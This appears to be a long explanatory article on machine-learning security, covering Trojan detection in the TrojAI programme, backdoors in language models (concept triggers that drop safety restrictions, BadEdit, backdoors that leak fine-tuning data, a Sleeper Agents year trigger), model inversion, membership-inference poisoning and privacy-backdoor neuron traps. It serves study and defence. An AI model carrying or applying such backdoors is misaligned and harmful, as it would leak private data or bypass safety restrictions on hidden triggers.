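They also tried to keep natural weaknesses out of the detection rounds. They aimed for high accuracy and made the models as robust to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that planted triggers would stand out. The main datasets excluded more than 28,000 models, some because their accuracy was too low and others because they were surplus. Competitors still had to build filters against false alarms. A model from a public website may not have been screened this way, so detectors may raise more false alarms on such models than TrojAI's scores suggest.

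One could argue that the distinction doesn't matter. A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign is dangerous whether somebody planted the response or the model learned it by accident, and the owner should fix the model either way. Wang and colleagues take this view of the 23 innocent classes. Reese and colleagues say that methods developed for Trojans can also find and fix safety flaws.

The origin of a pattern affects what the owner should do next. If a supplier planted it, the owner should stop trusting that supplier and suspect that the model contains other triggers. If the model learned it from clean data, the supplier may be honest, but other models trained on the same data may share the weakness.

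The appearance of the recovered pattern gives a clue. A pattern that looks like an aeroplane and produces the answer "airplane" is probably natural, while a white square that produces the same answer is more suspicious. *EX-RAY* (2021) proposes a systematic method for separating injected backdoors from natural features, based on "differential feature symmetry". But appearance can mislead, because an attacker can choose a trigger that looks natural. An attack by Lin and others builds its trigger by mixing harmless features that the model already recognises. Reese and colleagues also describe triggers that require no change to an image, such as the presence of a red car.

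### When defending against one attack helps the other

An attacker may alter both the input and the model, and *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) examines the two together. Changing both can make detection harder, as in the one-bit Rowhammer attack, which combines an optimised trigger with a tiny change to the model. The more an attacker can achieve through the input, the less they have to change in the model, which leaves fewer traces for weight analysis to find. The trigger also exploits features the model already had, so finding it is weaker evidence that somebody tampered with the model.

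Defences can interact as well. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), tested whether adversarial training, the standard defence against evasion, affects how easily a model learns a Trojan. They poisoned 5% of the training examples by adding a small patch to images of the target class, without changing any labels. They then trained one network normally and another on adversarial examples.

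| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under evasion | Trojan success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the Trojan much more effective on all three datasets. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each network relies on. An ordinary network uses many faint patterns that predict the label well, but small changes to the pixels can erase or reverse them. Adversarial training makes these patterns unreliable, so the network depends more on features that survive small changes, such as a bright patch. An evasion attacker who can change each pixel by only 8 brightness levels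 out of 255 cannot remove a white square, so the network can safely use it to predict the label.

Weng and colleagues call this a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. The conference that published the paper, NeurIPS (2020), also released a summary of the paper's reviews, which questions that description and suggests a narrower finding, that robust models rely on different features and so more readily pick up triggers consistent with an image's class.

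Some of Weng and colleagues' own results support the narrower version. On CIFAR-10, adding layers designed to remove noise raised the Trojan's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%, while accuracy under evasion stayed at 0%. On MNIST, combining those layers with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy under evasion, but the Trojan succeeded 20.8% of the time, barely more than in the ordinary network. Neither result would be expected if gaining robustness to evasion necessarily meant losing robustness to Trojans.

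Adversarial training may also make Trojans easier to remove. In a method based on Neural Cleanse, the defender recovers a trigger, adds it to images from every class and trains the model on them, so that the trigger no longer predicts any one label. Weng and colleagues tried this on ImageNet models with a complicated watermark as the trigger. The method cut the Trojan's success rate from 96.3% to 39.8% in an ordinary network, and from 49.7% to 4.0% in an adversarially trained one.

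However, the ordinary network had learned from mislabelled poison and the adversarially trained one from correctly labelled poison, so the better removal could be due to the labels, the training or both. The same problem affects the finding that two methods for filtering out poisoned data work badly with adversarial training. At a poisoning rate of 1% on ImageNet, the share of removed examples that were poisoned fell from 84.6% to 13.1% for one method and from 100% to 9.67% for the other. But correctly labelled poison is harder to spot however the network is trained.

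*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* reports that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on the type and size of the input changes used. The usual types protect against some trigger patterns but not others. A developer who uses adversarial training against evasion therefore can't assume that it also protects against Trojans, or that it always makes them worse.

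These results also make TrojAI's scores harder to interpret. Its test teams made their models robust to adversarial examples, and robust models may learn triggers differently from ordinary ones. Weng and colleagues' results suggest, but don't establish, that triggers are also easier to recover from robust models. If so, TrojAI may have overestimated how well trigger inversion works on ordinary models.

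### Finding Trojans in language models

Trigger inversion is harder for language models than for image models because tokens can't be changed gradually, as pixel colours can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and a trigger may be longer. The payload can also be any kind of text, so there may be no single target class to search for.

In one TrojAI round, however, defenders could find the triggers by prompting the models. The test teams had fine-tuned language models to produce a fixed response to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase was rare in ordinary text but common in the fine-tuning data, so a model given only "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer". A defender who didn't know the phrase could look for short prompts to which the model gave one continuation with unusually high probability.

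The test teams then made the payload less predictable. They used another language model to write training examples in which a question containing a trigger phrase received a correct answer that led into an advertisement for a fictional product. The Trojaned models then wrote new advertisements related to the user's question, so a defender could no longer look for one fixed response, although the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase.

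A Trojan's trigger doesn't have to be a specific phrase. Reese and colleagues describe an attack by Grimes and others that edits a model's weights directly so that a concept, such as computer science, acts as the trigger. Any text on that subject can then activate the payload, which may be to drop the model's safety restrictions. Searching for one suspicious phrase would not reveal this Trojan, because thousands of ordinary sentences work equally well as triggers. Another weight-editing attack, BadEdit, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions, and often succeeded nearly 100% of the time on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

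Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. The theoretical case for this is strong, but TrojAI itself produced less evidence on language models than on images. Only 194 of its 19,264 models (about 1%) were in the large-language-model rounds, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. The text triggers were inserted words and phrases, and the programme did not test triggers that change a whole passage, as a filter changes a whole photo. The concept triggers that make the problem look hardest come mainly from separate research.

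### Measuring removal

A buyer who finds a Trojan may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity. For language models, it is

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × M₁/M₀

Here S₀ and S₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and M₀ and M₁ are the model's scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, before and after. A repair scores 1 if it removes the Trojan without lowering the model's MMLU score, and doing nothing scores 0.

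Reese and colleagues reproduce a results table from the leaderboard, in which the best of seven entries scored 0.52. A repair would get that score if it cut the attack success rate by about half and left MMLU unchanged. An entry with the same name as the example code that the test team gave competitors scored 0.45, ahead of four others. Two entries left the models with MMLU scores of about 25% and 23%, which is no better than guessing because each question has four possible answers.

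These results support Reese and colleagues' view that nobody can yet remove a Trojan completely and reliably, but fidelity is a poor measure of a repair's usefulness. The least damaged models in the table scored about 59% on MMLU. If they scored roughly the same before repair, a repair that left a model useless, ignoring the trigger and guessing every answer, would have a fidelity of 0.25/0.59, or 0.42, which is higher than three of the seven entries. A buyer comparing repairs should look at the attack success rate and the loss of ability separately.

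## Model inversion, and Trojans built to leak data

In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to infer information about its training data. (Trigger inversion, despite its similar name, is a defence.) Model inversion leaves the model unchanged, while a Trojan changes what the model does. An attacker can also combine the two by altering a model so that it leaks more information than it otherwise would.

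### Inferring a gene from a dose

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) describes the first model inversion attack, whose example was the dosing of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers publish linear models that predict the dose from a patient's age, height, other medicines and genetic markers. They often keep the patient records private, but anyone can use the models.

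The attacker knows a patient's actual dose y and some of the patient's other details, and wants the genetic marker. For each possible value v of the marker, the attacker computes

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x′)) ∏ pᵢ(x′ᵢ)

The sum runs over every possible patient record x′ that has the marker v and matches the known details. For each record, the model predicts a dose f(x′), and π(y, f(x′)) is the probability that the true dose is y given that prediction. The attacker can estimate π from the model's published error. Each pᵢ(x′ᵢ) is the share of people in the dataset with the value x′ᵢ for attribute i. The attacker guesses the marker with the highest score.

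Suppose the marker is the only unknown, its three possible values are equally common, and the model predicts weekly doses of 42, 32 and 22 mg for them. The patient takes 25 mg, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg. The three values then have probabilities of about 12%, 40% and 48%. The attacker guesses the third value, but will often be wrong.

The attack identified the VKORC1 marker with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common value. A model trained directly to predict the marker was only about 5 points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor a directly trained model beat the 75% accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

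Fredrikson and colleagues also tested differential privacy as a defence, which adds random noise during training so that including or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With ε at 1 or below, the attack on VKORC1 did little better than guessing. But in simulated clinical trials, models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk from giving every patient the same starting dose.

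### Recovering a face from a name

The 2014 attack has to try every combination of unknown values, which is impossible for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used gradient descent instead. Their attacker has a face-recognition network and the name of one person it recognises, and looks for the image x that minimises

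c(x) = 1 − P(name | x)

where P(name | x) is the network's confidence that x shows that person. The attacker starts with a blank image and repeats the step

x ← x − λ∇ₓc(x)

up to 5,000 times, stopping early if 100 steps bring no improvement. An evasion attacker who wants a particular wrong answer does almost the same calculation, but starts from a real picture and has to stay close to it. The inversion attacker can change the image as much as necessary.

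The researchers trained three kinds of network on seven photographs each of 40 people. They showed online workers a reconstructed face beside five real photographs and asked them to pick the same person or answer that none matched. Reconstructing a face from the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, took 1.4 seconds. Workers identified the right person up to 87% of the time when that person's photograph was present. Their overall accuracy, including cases where "none" was correct, was 75%, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six options. The two networks with hidden layers produced fainter or blurrier faces and took 11 to 22 minutes.

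All these attacks used the networks' weights. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient pixel by pixel, as in evasion. This took about a minute for the simplest network, but would have taken 50 to 80 days for the others. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the confidence scores made their attacks much less effective, but they did not test whether an attacker could adapt to this.

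### What a generative prior adds

The 2015 method fails on deeper networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three networks trained to recognise 1,000 celebrities from 30,000 photographs. The target networks classified the reconstructed images as the right people, but a separate classifier recognised none of them. The images were meaningless patterns, which Zhang and colleagues compare to adversarial examples. A network can assign a name with high confidence to many images, very few of which look like a face.

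They therefore restricted the search to realistic faces. The attacker first trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public photographs of other people. A GAN has a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and a discriminator D, which scores how real the picture looks. The attacker then searches for the z that minimises

−D(G(z)) − λ log P(name | G(z))

The first term is low when the picture looks like a real face, and the second is low when the target network assigns a high probability to the named person. The GAN supplies a prior, meaning general information about what faces look like, and the target network supplies information specific to that person.

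With this method, the separate classifier recognised 28%, 44% and 46% of the faces reconstructed from the three networks. The GAN scored 0% without the target network, so the identifying information must have come from that network. When the attacker already had a photograph with the middle of the face hidden, the attack scored between 78% and 82%, compared with 34% for a GAN that filled in the gap without using the target network.

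Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under their definitions, the more a model relies on a sensitive feature to make predictions, the more vulnerable it is to inversion. They argue that the vulnerability is unavoidable in highly predictive models, because the attacker exploits the same connection between features and labels that makes the model accurate.

This also limits differential privacy as a defence. In experiments on handwritten digits, the attack still recovered private information at ε = 0.1. Differential privacy hides whether any one image was in the training set, but the model can still learn what a class looks like. In the warfarin study, a small ε did protect the genetic marker, probably because the noise also made it harder for the model to learn the relationship between gene and dose.

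Later attacks use better priors. The 2024 survey *Model Inversion Attacks* describes one that replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. Another keeps retraining the generator on its own most stable reconstructions.

### A training record or a typical member?

Inversion finds an input that the model strongly associates with a label, but that input need not match any training record. If the label is "cat", even a perfect attack might produce only a typical cat, which reveals nothing private. In face recognition, however, each class contains one person, so a typical member of the class is a picture of that person, even if it matches none of the training photographs. Zhang and colleagues describe their goal as learning which private features go with a label, and distinguish this from recovering the features in a specific training dataset.

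Vassilev and colleagues classify model inversion under "data reconstruction" in NIST's taxonomy. That term suggests that the attacker recovers actual records, but many inversion attacks recover less than that.

In the warfarin study, the attack inferred VKORC1 genotype only 3 percentage points more accurately for patients in the training data than for other patients. Most of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the general relationship between gene and dose, so leaving a patient's record out of the training set would have given that patient little protection.

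A different experiment gives stronger evidence of a risk to people in the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys. A commercial service had published the trees with counts of how many respondents followed each path, which reveal information about those respondents. In a survey on marital infidelity, the attack produced no false positives among people in the training data, although it identified only 21.1% of those who had admitted cheating. It was much less precise for people outside the training data.

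In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) question even the successful face reconstructions. Researchers usually measure success as Zhang and colleagues did, by checking whether a second classifier recognises the right person. The paper points out that this classifier has learned the same task from the same private data as the target network, so an adversarial example that fools one may also fool the other.

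They gave a second classifier reconstructions that did not look like the intended person. In one test, it accepted 89.04% of them as that person. As a control, they paired photographs of strangers with randomly chosen names, and the classifier accepted only 0.94% of these pairs.

Ho and colleagues then re-scored 27 combinations of attack, network and dataset. They showed Google's Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that can compare images, each reconstructed face beside four real photographs and asked whether they showed the same person. All the attacks in this selection use a generative prior:

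| Attack | Private photographs | Attacker's public images | Usual score | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 90.1% | 79.9% |

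No attack reached 80% accuracy when Gemini judged the reconstructions. The usual score, based on a second classifier, can be a poor measure of success. For the PLGMI attack with CelebA images, the second classifier accepted 98.46% of the reconstructions that Gemini judged correct and 99.49% of those that Gemini judged wrong, so it did not separate the two groups.

Gemini also makes mistakes. On real photographs, it recognised 93.84% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 4.41% of non-matching pairs. Errors of this size cannot explain a fall from 91.4% to 28.4%, although Gemini may be less reliable on artificial faces than on photographs. The privacy risk is still serious, because an attacker with public images similar to the private ones could produce a recognisable face for most of the people in some of these datasets.

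### Other ways to take information out

In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership can be sensitive if, for example, all the data came from patients with one disease. In *model extraction*, the attacker wants the model instead of its training data. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* defines model extraction as creating a substitute that does the same task at least as well as the target. *Verbatim extraction* recovers exact text from a language model's training data, such as a credit card number, whereas inversion may produce only something similar to the training data.

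None of these attacks requires any change to the target model. Someone planting a Trojan can also use inversion as a preliminary step, as Liu, Ma and colleagues did when they lacked training data. In the attacks described next, the attacker instead interferes first to extract private data later.

### Poisoning one record to expose another

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) show that an attacker who can add examples to a training set can learn more about other people's records in it. The attacker adds the examples once, takes no other part in the training, and can then only query the finished model.

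Suppose the attacker has a photograph x with the correct label "ship" and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attacker needs the original's presence to affect how the model classifies x as much as possible. Adding more correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would then classify x confidently whether or not the original was there.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the majority label of the most similar training examples, shows how this can work. Suppose it uses three neighbours, and the attacker wants to know whether x, labelled "ship", was in the original training data. The attacker adds one copy of x labelled "ship", one labelled "truck", and a very slightly altered copy also labelled "truck", then queries the classifier once with x. If the original was in the data, the three nearest examples are the original and the two exact copies,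 so "ship" wins by two votes to one. Otherwise, the three nearest are the attacker's own examples, and "truck" wins.

Mislabelling has a similar but less clear-cut effect on neural networks. The attacker adds several copies of x, all with the same wrong label, so that the correctly labelled original becomes an outlier. In one experiment, a network trained without poison was at least 99.98% confident that a picture showed a ship, whether or not the picture was in the training data. With 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the picture was in the data and between 0% and 2.4% when it was not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore indicated that the picture was in the data.

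Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on 250 CIFAR-10 images. They set it to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 images that were not in the training data. Without poisoning, it identified 7% of the targets that were in the training data. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each target raised this to 59%. Attacking all 250 images at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled copies, lowered the network's accuracy from 92% to 88%. An attack on a single person would need only a few copies and should lower accuracy much less. The attacker would also need an exact or similar copy of the target's record, which limits who could carry out the attack.

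Poisoning weakened protection most for the images that were safest without it, so even ordinary records are at risk. Among the 5% that were hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 43%.

The researchers also tested a language model by hiding a six-digit secret in its training text. The median number of guesses an attacker needed to find the secret fell from 9,018 without poisoning to 230 with 64 poisoned sentences.

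In another scenario, two hospitals train a model together using cryptography that hides each hospital's data from the other. One hospital follows the protocol but gives all its own examples the same label. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 images, where the attacker tried to identify half of the other party's training examples, this poisoning cut the share of false identifications from 24% to 3%. The cryptography protects the data only during training, so the finished model can still reveal information about it.

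The membership attack in *Truth Serum* poisons the training data but does not plant a Trojan. The mislabelled copies change the model's response to one known record, as in targeted poisoning, and no reusable trigger changes its response to other inputs. The attacker wants to learn from the model's confidence whether the record was in the training data, not to make the model give a particular answer.

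### Pretrained models that capture private data

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how a supplier can alter a model's weights so that, when a company downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private records, the weights store some of those records. To recover them, the supplier needs to see the fine-tuned weights, for example because the company publishes them.

The simplest version uses a single neuron with output

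h = ReLU(w·x + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the neuron is active only when w·x + b is positive. The attacker chooses w and b so that very few inputs activate it. When a private example x̂ does, the neuron's weights change by

Δw = −ηg x̂ and Δb = −ηg

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The change in w is a multiple of the private example, and the change in b is the multiplier. The attacker knows the original values, so dividing Δw by Δb gives x̂. For example, if x̂ is (0.2, 0.8) and ηg is 5, w changes by (−1, −4) and b by −5, and the division gives (0.2, 0.8).

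Fine-tuning usually continues for thousands of steps, and later examples could overwrite the captured one. Feng and Tramèr therefore make the neuron shut down after one use. For any later input x, the update has changed the sum inside the ReLU by

−ηg(x̂·x + 1)

If all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the part in brackets is at least 1. A large positive g then pushes the sum below zero for every input, so the neuron stays inactive. An inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero, so the captured example remains in the weights until training ends.

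The attacker makes g large and positive by connecting the neuron to the output through a very large weight. When the neuron activates, its signal overwhelms the rest of the network and produces an essentially random answer. With ten classes, that answer has a 90% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the training step reduces the neuron's output, which shuts the neuron down. If the answer is right, the neuron stays active and usually captures nothing useful.

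The attacker also has to set how easily the neuron activates. With 50,000 training examples in batches of 64, it should activate for more than one example in 50,000, or it may never activate at all. It should also activate for far fewer than one in 64, or several examples in the same batch may activate it and leave a mixture. Because this range is wide, the attacker needs only a rough idea of the private data.

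Feng and Tramèr tested the design in a small network for CIFAR-10 images, using 64 of its 256 hidden neurons as traps. Most of the recovered images were indistinguishable from the originals. They also built traps into two transformers, the image model ViT and the text model BERT, and recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples across several tasks. Several traps have to activate together to capture a whole sentence instead of single words from many sentences. These attacks assume that the victim adjusts all of the model's weights, so methods that adjust only a few may not trigger the traps in the same way.

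An attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model recovers less data, but can still extract complete examples from simple models. The altered models also allow membership inference with 100% accuracy. Feng and Tramèr used this attack to test a common form of differentially private training and found that the leakage came close to the theoretical maximum. Some developers choose a loose limit, such as ε above 9, because they expect real leakage to be much lower. At ε = 9, one person's record could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 8,000, so the guarantee offers little protection if an attacker can reach the limit.

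Whether a data trap counts as a Trojan depends on whether "what the model does" includes how its weights change during training. Like a Trojan, the trap is hidden, has little effect on ordinary performance, and activates on particular inputs. But those inputs are the victim's own examples, and the payload is a change in the weights rather than an output the attacker chose. Once the trap has closed, no input activates it. A data trap fits a broad description of a Trojan as a malicious, hidden modification, but not the formal objective, which requires a chosen output for triggered inputs.

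Another paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors*, by Wen and others (2024), describes a poisoned model that makes membership inference on the fine-tuning data more accurate. The attacker needs only query access to the fine-tuned model. The method works on image encoders and two kinds of language model. Wen and others suggest that developers publish checksums so users can detect altered copies of a well-known model.

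### Recovering fine-tuning data through queries

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a more direct theft from language models. The creator of an open model plants a backdoor before release, using supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Another developer then fine-tunes the model on private data and offers it as a service. Through that service, the creator can make the model output the queries in the private training set, without seeing the fine-tuned weights.

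Under ideal conditions, the attack recovered nearly all the training queries word for word, and it worked better on larger models. Those conditions may be hard to meet in practice. The researchers tried two kinds of defence, simple detection and adding noise during the later fine-tuning, but neither fully solved the problem.

This attack fits the definition of a Trojan better than a data trap does, if the model otherwise works normally. The attacker's query is the trigger, and the private text is the payload. In the formal objective, τ(y) specifies the payload in advance, but here the attacker can't do that because the victim has not yet supplied the data. The attacker instead trains the model to reproduce whatever it later learns. As with Trojans that fine-tuning activates, tests before fine-tuning can't show the leak.

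## The attacks compared on one small classifier

A classifier with three weights is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose a lender scores each loan application with

s = 2x₁ − 2x₂ + w₃x₃

and accepts it if s is above 0. All inputs lie between 0 and 1. The applicant's savings are x₁ and their debts are x₂, both rescaled. The third input, x₃, is a field on the form that ordinary applicants leave empty, so it is 0 in all ordinary data. In the clean model, w₃ is 0. An application of (0.2, 0.8, 0) scores 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, and the lender refuses it.

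We can count the damage from each attack if we assume that training on ordinary applications always brings the first two weights back to 2 and −2, and that every combination of savings and debts is equally common. The clean model then accepts half of all applications.

### Evasion

The refused applicant wants a better answer from the same model. The gradient of s with respect to the input is (2, −2, 0), so the applicant should raise x₁, lower x₂ and ignore x₃. Changing both by ε adds 4ε to the score, and any ε above 0.3 is enough to reverse the refusal. With ε = 0.35, the application becomes (0.55, 0.45, 0) and scores 0.2. This is evasion only if the new figures are false, since an applicant who had really saved more and paid off debts would deserve the approval.

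A change of 0.35 is large because only two inputs affect the score. In an image classifier with hundreds of inputs, much smaller changes to each input can add up to the same effect.

The same change also works for other people. Adding 0.35 to x₁ and subtracting 0.35 from x₂, while keeping both between 0 and 1, turns 91% of refusals into acceptances. This is a universal perturbation, and it leaves the model unchanged.

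### The same Trojan planted in two ways

Suppose someone with write access to the model file changes w₃ from 0 to 3. Ordinary applications have x₃ = 0, so their scores don't change, and the lender's tests give the same results. But an applicant who enters 1 in the empty field gains 3 points. The lowest ordinary score is −2, for (0, 1, 0), so every application with x₃ = 1 now scores at least 1. The trigger therefore works for every applicant, including those who tell the truth about their savings and debts.

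Any w₃ above 2 has this effect, and an attacker can also raise w₃ above 2 through the training data. As in the earlier toy classifiers, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) be the probability of "accept". Under logistic loss, a gradient step of size 1 adds (y − p)xᵢ to each weight wᵢ, where y is 1 for the label "accept" and 0 for "refuse", so an example with x₃ = 0 does not change w₃.

The attacker adds the example (0, 0, 1) with the label "accept". Its first two values are 0, so training on it doesn't change the first two weights. Its score is 0 at first, so p is 0.5 and the first step raises w₃ to 0.5. Later steps are smaller. They raise w₃ to 0.88, then 1.17, and past 2 on the eighth step. Steps on ordinary applications in between don't change w₃.

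The poisoned example's other two values matter too. If the attacker uses (0.2, 0.8, 1) instead, p starts at 0.23, and one step moves the weights to about (2.15, −1.39, 0.77). The third weight rises faster, but ordinary scores also shift. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method by Nelson and others that excludes a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This method could catch (0.2, 0.8, 1) but would keep (0, 0, 1), because that example has no effect on ordinary applications.

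Further training on ordinary data corrects the first two weights and leaves w₃ unchanged, unless the training program uses weight decay. Many programs do, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and nothing in the ordinary data would push w₃ back up. If each step removes 0.1% of every weight, w₃ falls from 3 to below 2 after 406 steps, and the trigger starts to fail for the applicants with the lowest scores.

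An owner who reads the weights will notice that w₃ is 3 instead of 0, at least in a model with only three weights. But a nonzero w₃ doesn't prove tampering. Developers usually start training from random weights, and without weight decay w₃ would keep its starting value for the same reason that a planted value survives. A starting value of 1.5 would be a natural Trojan, because it would be enough for (0.2, 0.8, 1) to score 0.3 and get the loan.

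### Poisoning without a trigger

Suppose the attacker instead labels (0.2, 0.8, 0) "accept". One step moves the first two weights to the same values as before, about 2.15 and −1.39, but w₃ stays at 0. The applicant's score rises only to −0.68, so the lender still refuses the loan. However, the model now accepts 36% of the applications that the clean model refused. For example, the score for (0.3, 0.4, 0) rises from −0.2 to 0.09.

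After three such steps the applicant scores 0.15 and gets the loan, but the altered model also approves 83% of the applicants whom the clean model refused. That would suit an attacker who wanted to make the model useless, but it makes an attack meant to get a single loan very easy to notice.

Targeted poisoning works better in models with enough capacity to treat one input differently from its neighbours, such as the dog-and-fish classifier. The small classifier here has only two weights that respond to ordinary applications. Vassilev and colleagues report that standard performance measures usually reveal availability poisoning, but they call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

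In this model the damage is also easy to repair. Once the lender removes the poisoned example, ordinary training brings both weights back to their original values.

### Inversion

An inversion attacker can search for the application that gets the highest score. For the clean model, this is (1, 0, x₃), with any value of x₃, and it scores 2. This is the lender's ideal applicant, who has the most savings and no debts, and does not necessarily match anyone in the training data.

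The attacker learns something more private by combining the model with facts about one person, as in the warfarin attack. Suppose the attacker knows that a neighbour has savings of 0.2, left the third field empty and received a score of −1.2. Solving 0.4 − 2x₂ = −1.2 gives debts of 0.8. If the attacker knows that the lender refused the loan but doesn't know the score, the same reasoning shows only that the debts are at least 0.2.

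For the Trojaned model with w₃ = 3, the highest-scoring application is (1, 0, 1), with a score of 5. Its third field is filled in, which no ordinary application has, so the calculation exposes the trigger. It doesn't expose poisoning without a trigger, because the weights 2.15 and −1.39 have the same signs as the originals and the highest-scoring application is still (1, 0, x₃). In a deep network, the highest-scoring input is often a meaningless pattern, and a trigger inside it would be much harder to recognise.

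### The attacks side by side

| Attack | What changes | When | Access needed | What persists in the model | What the owner can observe | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input | Each time the attacker uses the model | Control of the input, plus the weights, queries or a substitute model to find the change | Nothing | Possibly an odd input; the weights are unaltered | Integrity |
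| Trojan by editing | w₃, directly | After training, sometimes during use | Write access to the weights; someone must also supply the trigger | A high w₃ | Normal ordinary scores; a changed weight, if there is a clean copy to compare | Integrity |
| Trojan by poisoning | Training data, and through it w₃ | Before or during training | Power to add or alter examples; someone must also supply the trigger | A high w₃ | Normal ordinary scores; examples with x₃ = 1, if the owner has the data | Integrity |
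| Poisoning without a trigger | Training data, and through it w₁ and w₂ | Before or during training | Power to add or alter examples | Shifted weights, until clean retraining | Wrong answers on ordinary inputs, though perhaps only one in a large network | Availability or integrity, depending on the aim |
| Model inversion | Nothing | After training | The weights, or queries that return scores | Nothing | Possibly unusual queries; nothing if the attacker has a copy | Privacy |

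For the Trojan, the last column applies when the payload is a wrong answer. A Trojan that makes a model reveal its fine-tuning data violates privacy instead.

### Questions for classifying a case

A few questions, asked in order, separate these attacks:

1. Did anyone tamper with the victim's model, or with the data or code used to train it? If so, go to question 3.
2. What does the attacker want from the unaltered model? If it is a wrong answer, the attack is evasion. If it is information about the training data, it is model inversion or another privacy attack.
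3. Does some feature of the input, or of its context, produce the attacker's chosen behaviour even on inputs the attacker never saw, while the model otherwise works normally? If so, the model has a Trojan. If not, and the attacker used the training data, this is poisoning without a trigger.
4. What did the attacker tamper with? Changing examples is data poisoning, and changing weights or training updates is model poisoning. This answer is added to the answer to question 3 and doesn't replace it.

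The answers lead to the label "a Trojan planted by model poisoning" for the classifier with w₃ = 3 and "a Trojan planted by data poisoning" for the one trained on (0, 0, 1). Someone with only the two finished models can answer question 3 but may not be able to answer question 4.

Some attacks don't fit any of the five types in the table. One is the energy-latency attack, which Vassilev and colleagues class as an availability attack. The attacker needs only query access and tries to disrupt the service, for example with inputs that take unusually long to process. The model is unaltered and its answers may all be correct, so question 2 gives no result.

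Subpopulation poisoning is harder to classify. The attacker poisons examples from one group, such as applicants from a particular town, and the model then gives wrong answers for other members of the group too, including people the attacker never knew about. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this under targeted poisoning, but the town also meets most of the test in question 3. Whether the model "otherwise works normally" depends on the size of the group. If one applicant in 10,000 comes from the town, an ordinary test will probably miss the problem, and "Trojan" is a reasonable name. If one in five does, clean accuracy will fall noticeably, so the behaviour is hardly hidden.

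### Does a Trojan require control of both training and test data?

Vassilev and colleagues say that every backdoor attack needs control of both the training data and the test data, and that no other published attack does.

The edited classifier is a counterexample to the claim about backdoors, because the attacker changed w₃ in a finished model and never touched the training data. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge in their next sentence that an attacker can produce a backdoor by modifying a model's parameters. They also include backdoors in a network's structure, which don't need poisoned data either. PromptRiskDB, an online collection of AI security cases, includes an exercise in which Microsoft researchers showed that models already deployed in mobile apps were vulnerable to backdoors through "neural payload injection".

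Control of the test data isn't always necessary either. Suppose x₃ records whether an application arrived in 2027 or later. It is 0 in all the lender's existing data, but on 1 January 2027 it becomes 1 for everybody, and a model with w₃ = 3 starts to accept every application. An attacker who wanted to ruin the lender would only have to wait. If the attacker had edited the weight directly, the attack would require control of neither the training data nor the test data. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment also used the year as a trigger, stated in the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues mention face-recognition Trojans triggered by sunglasses or earrings, which people with no connection to the attacker could activate by wearing them.

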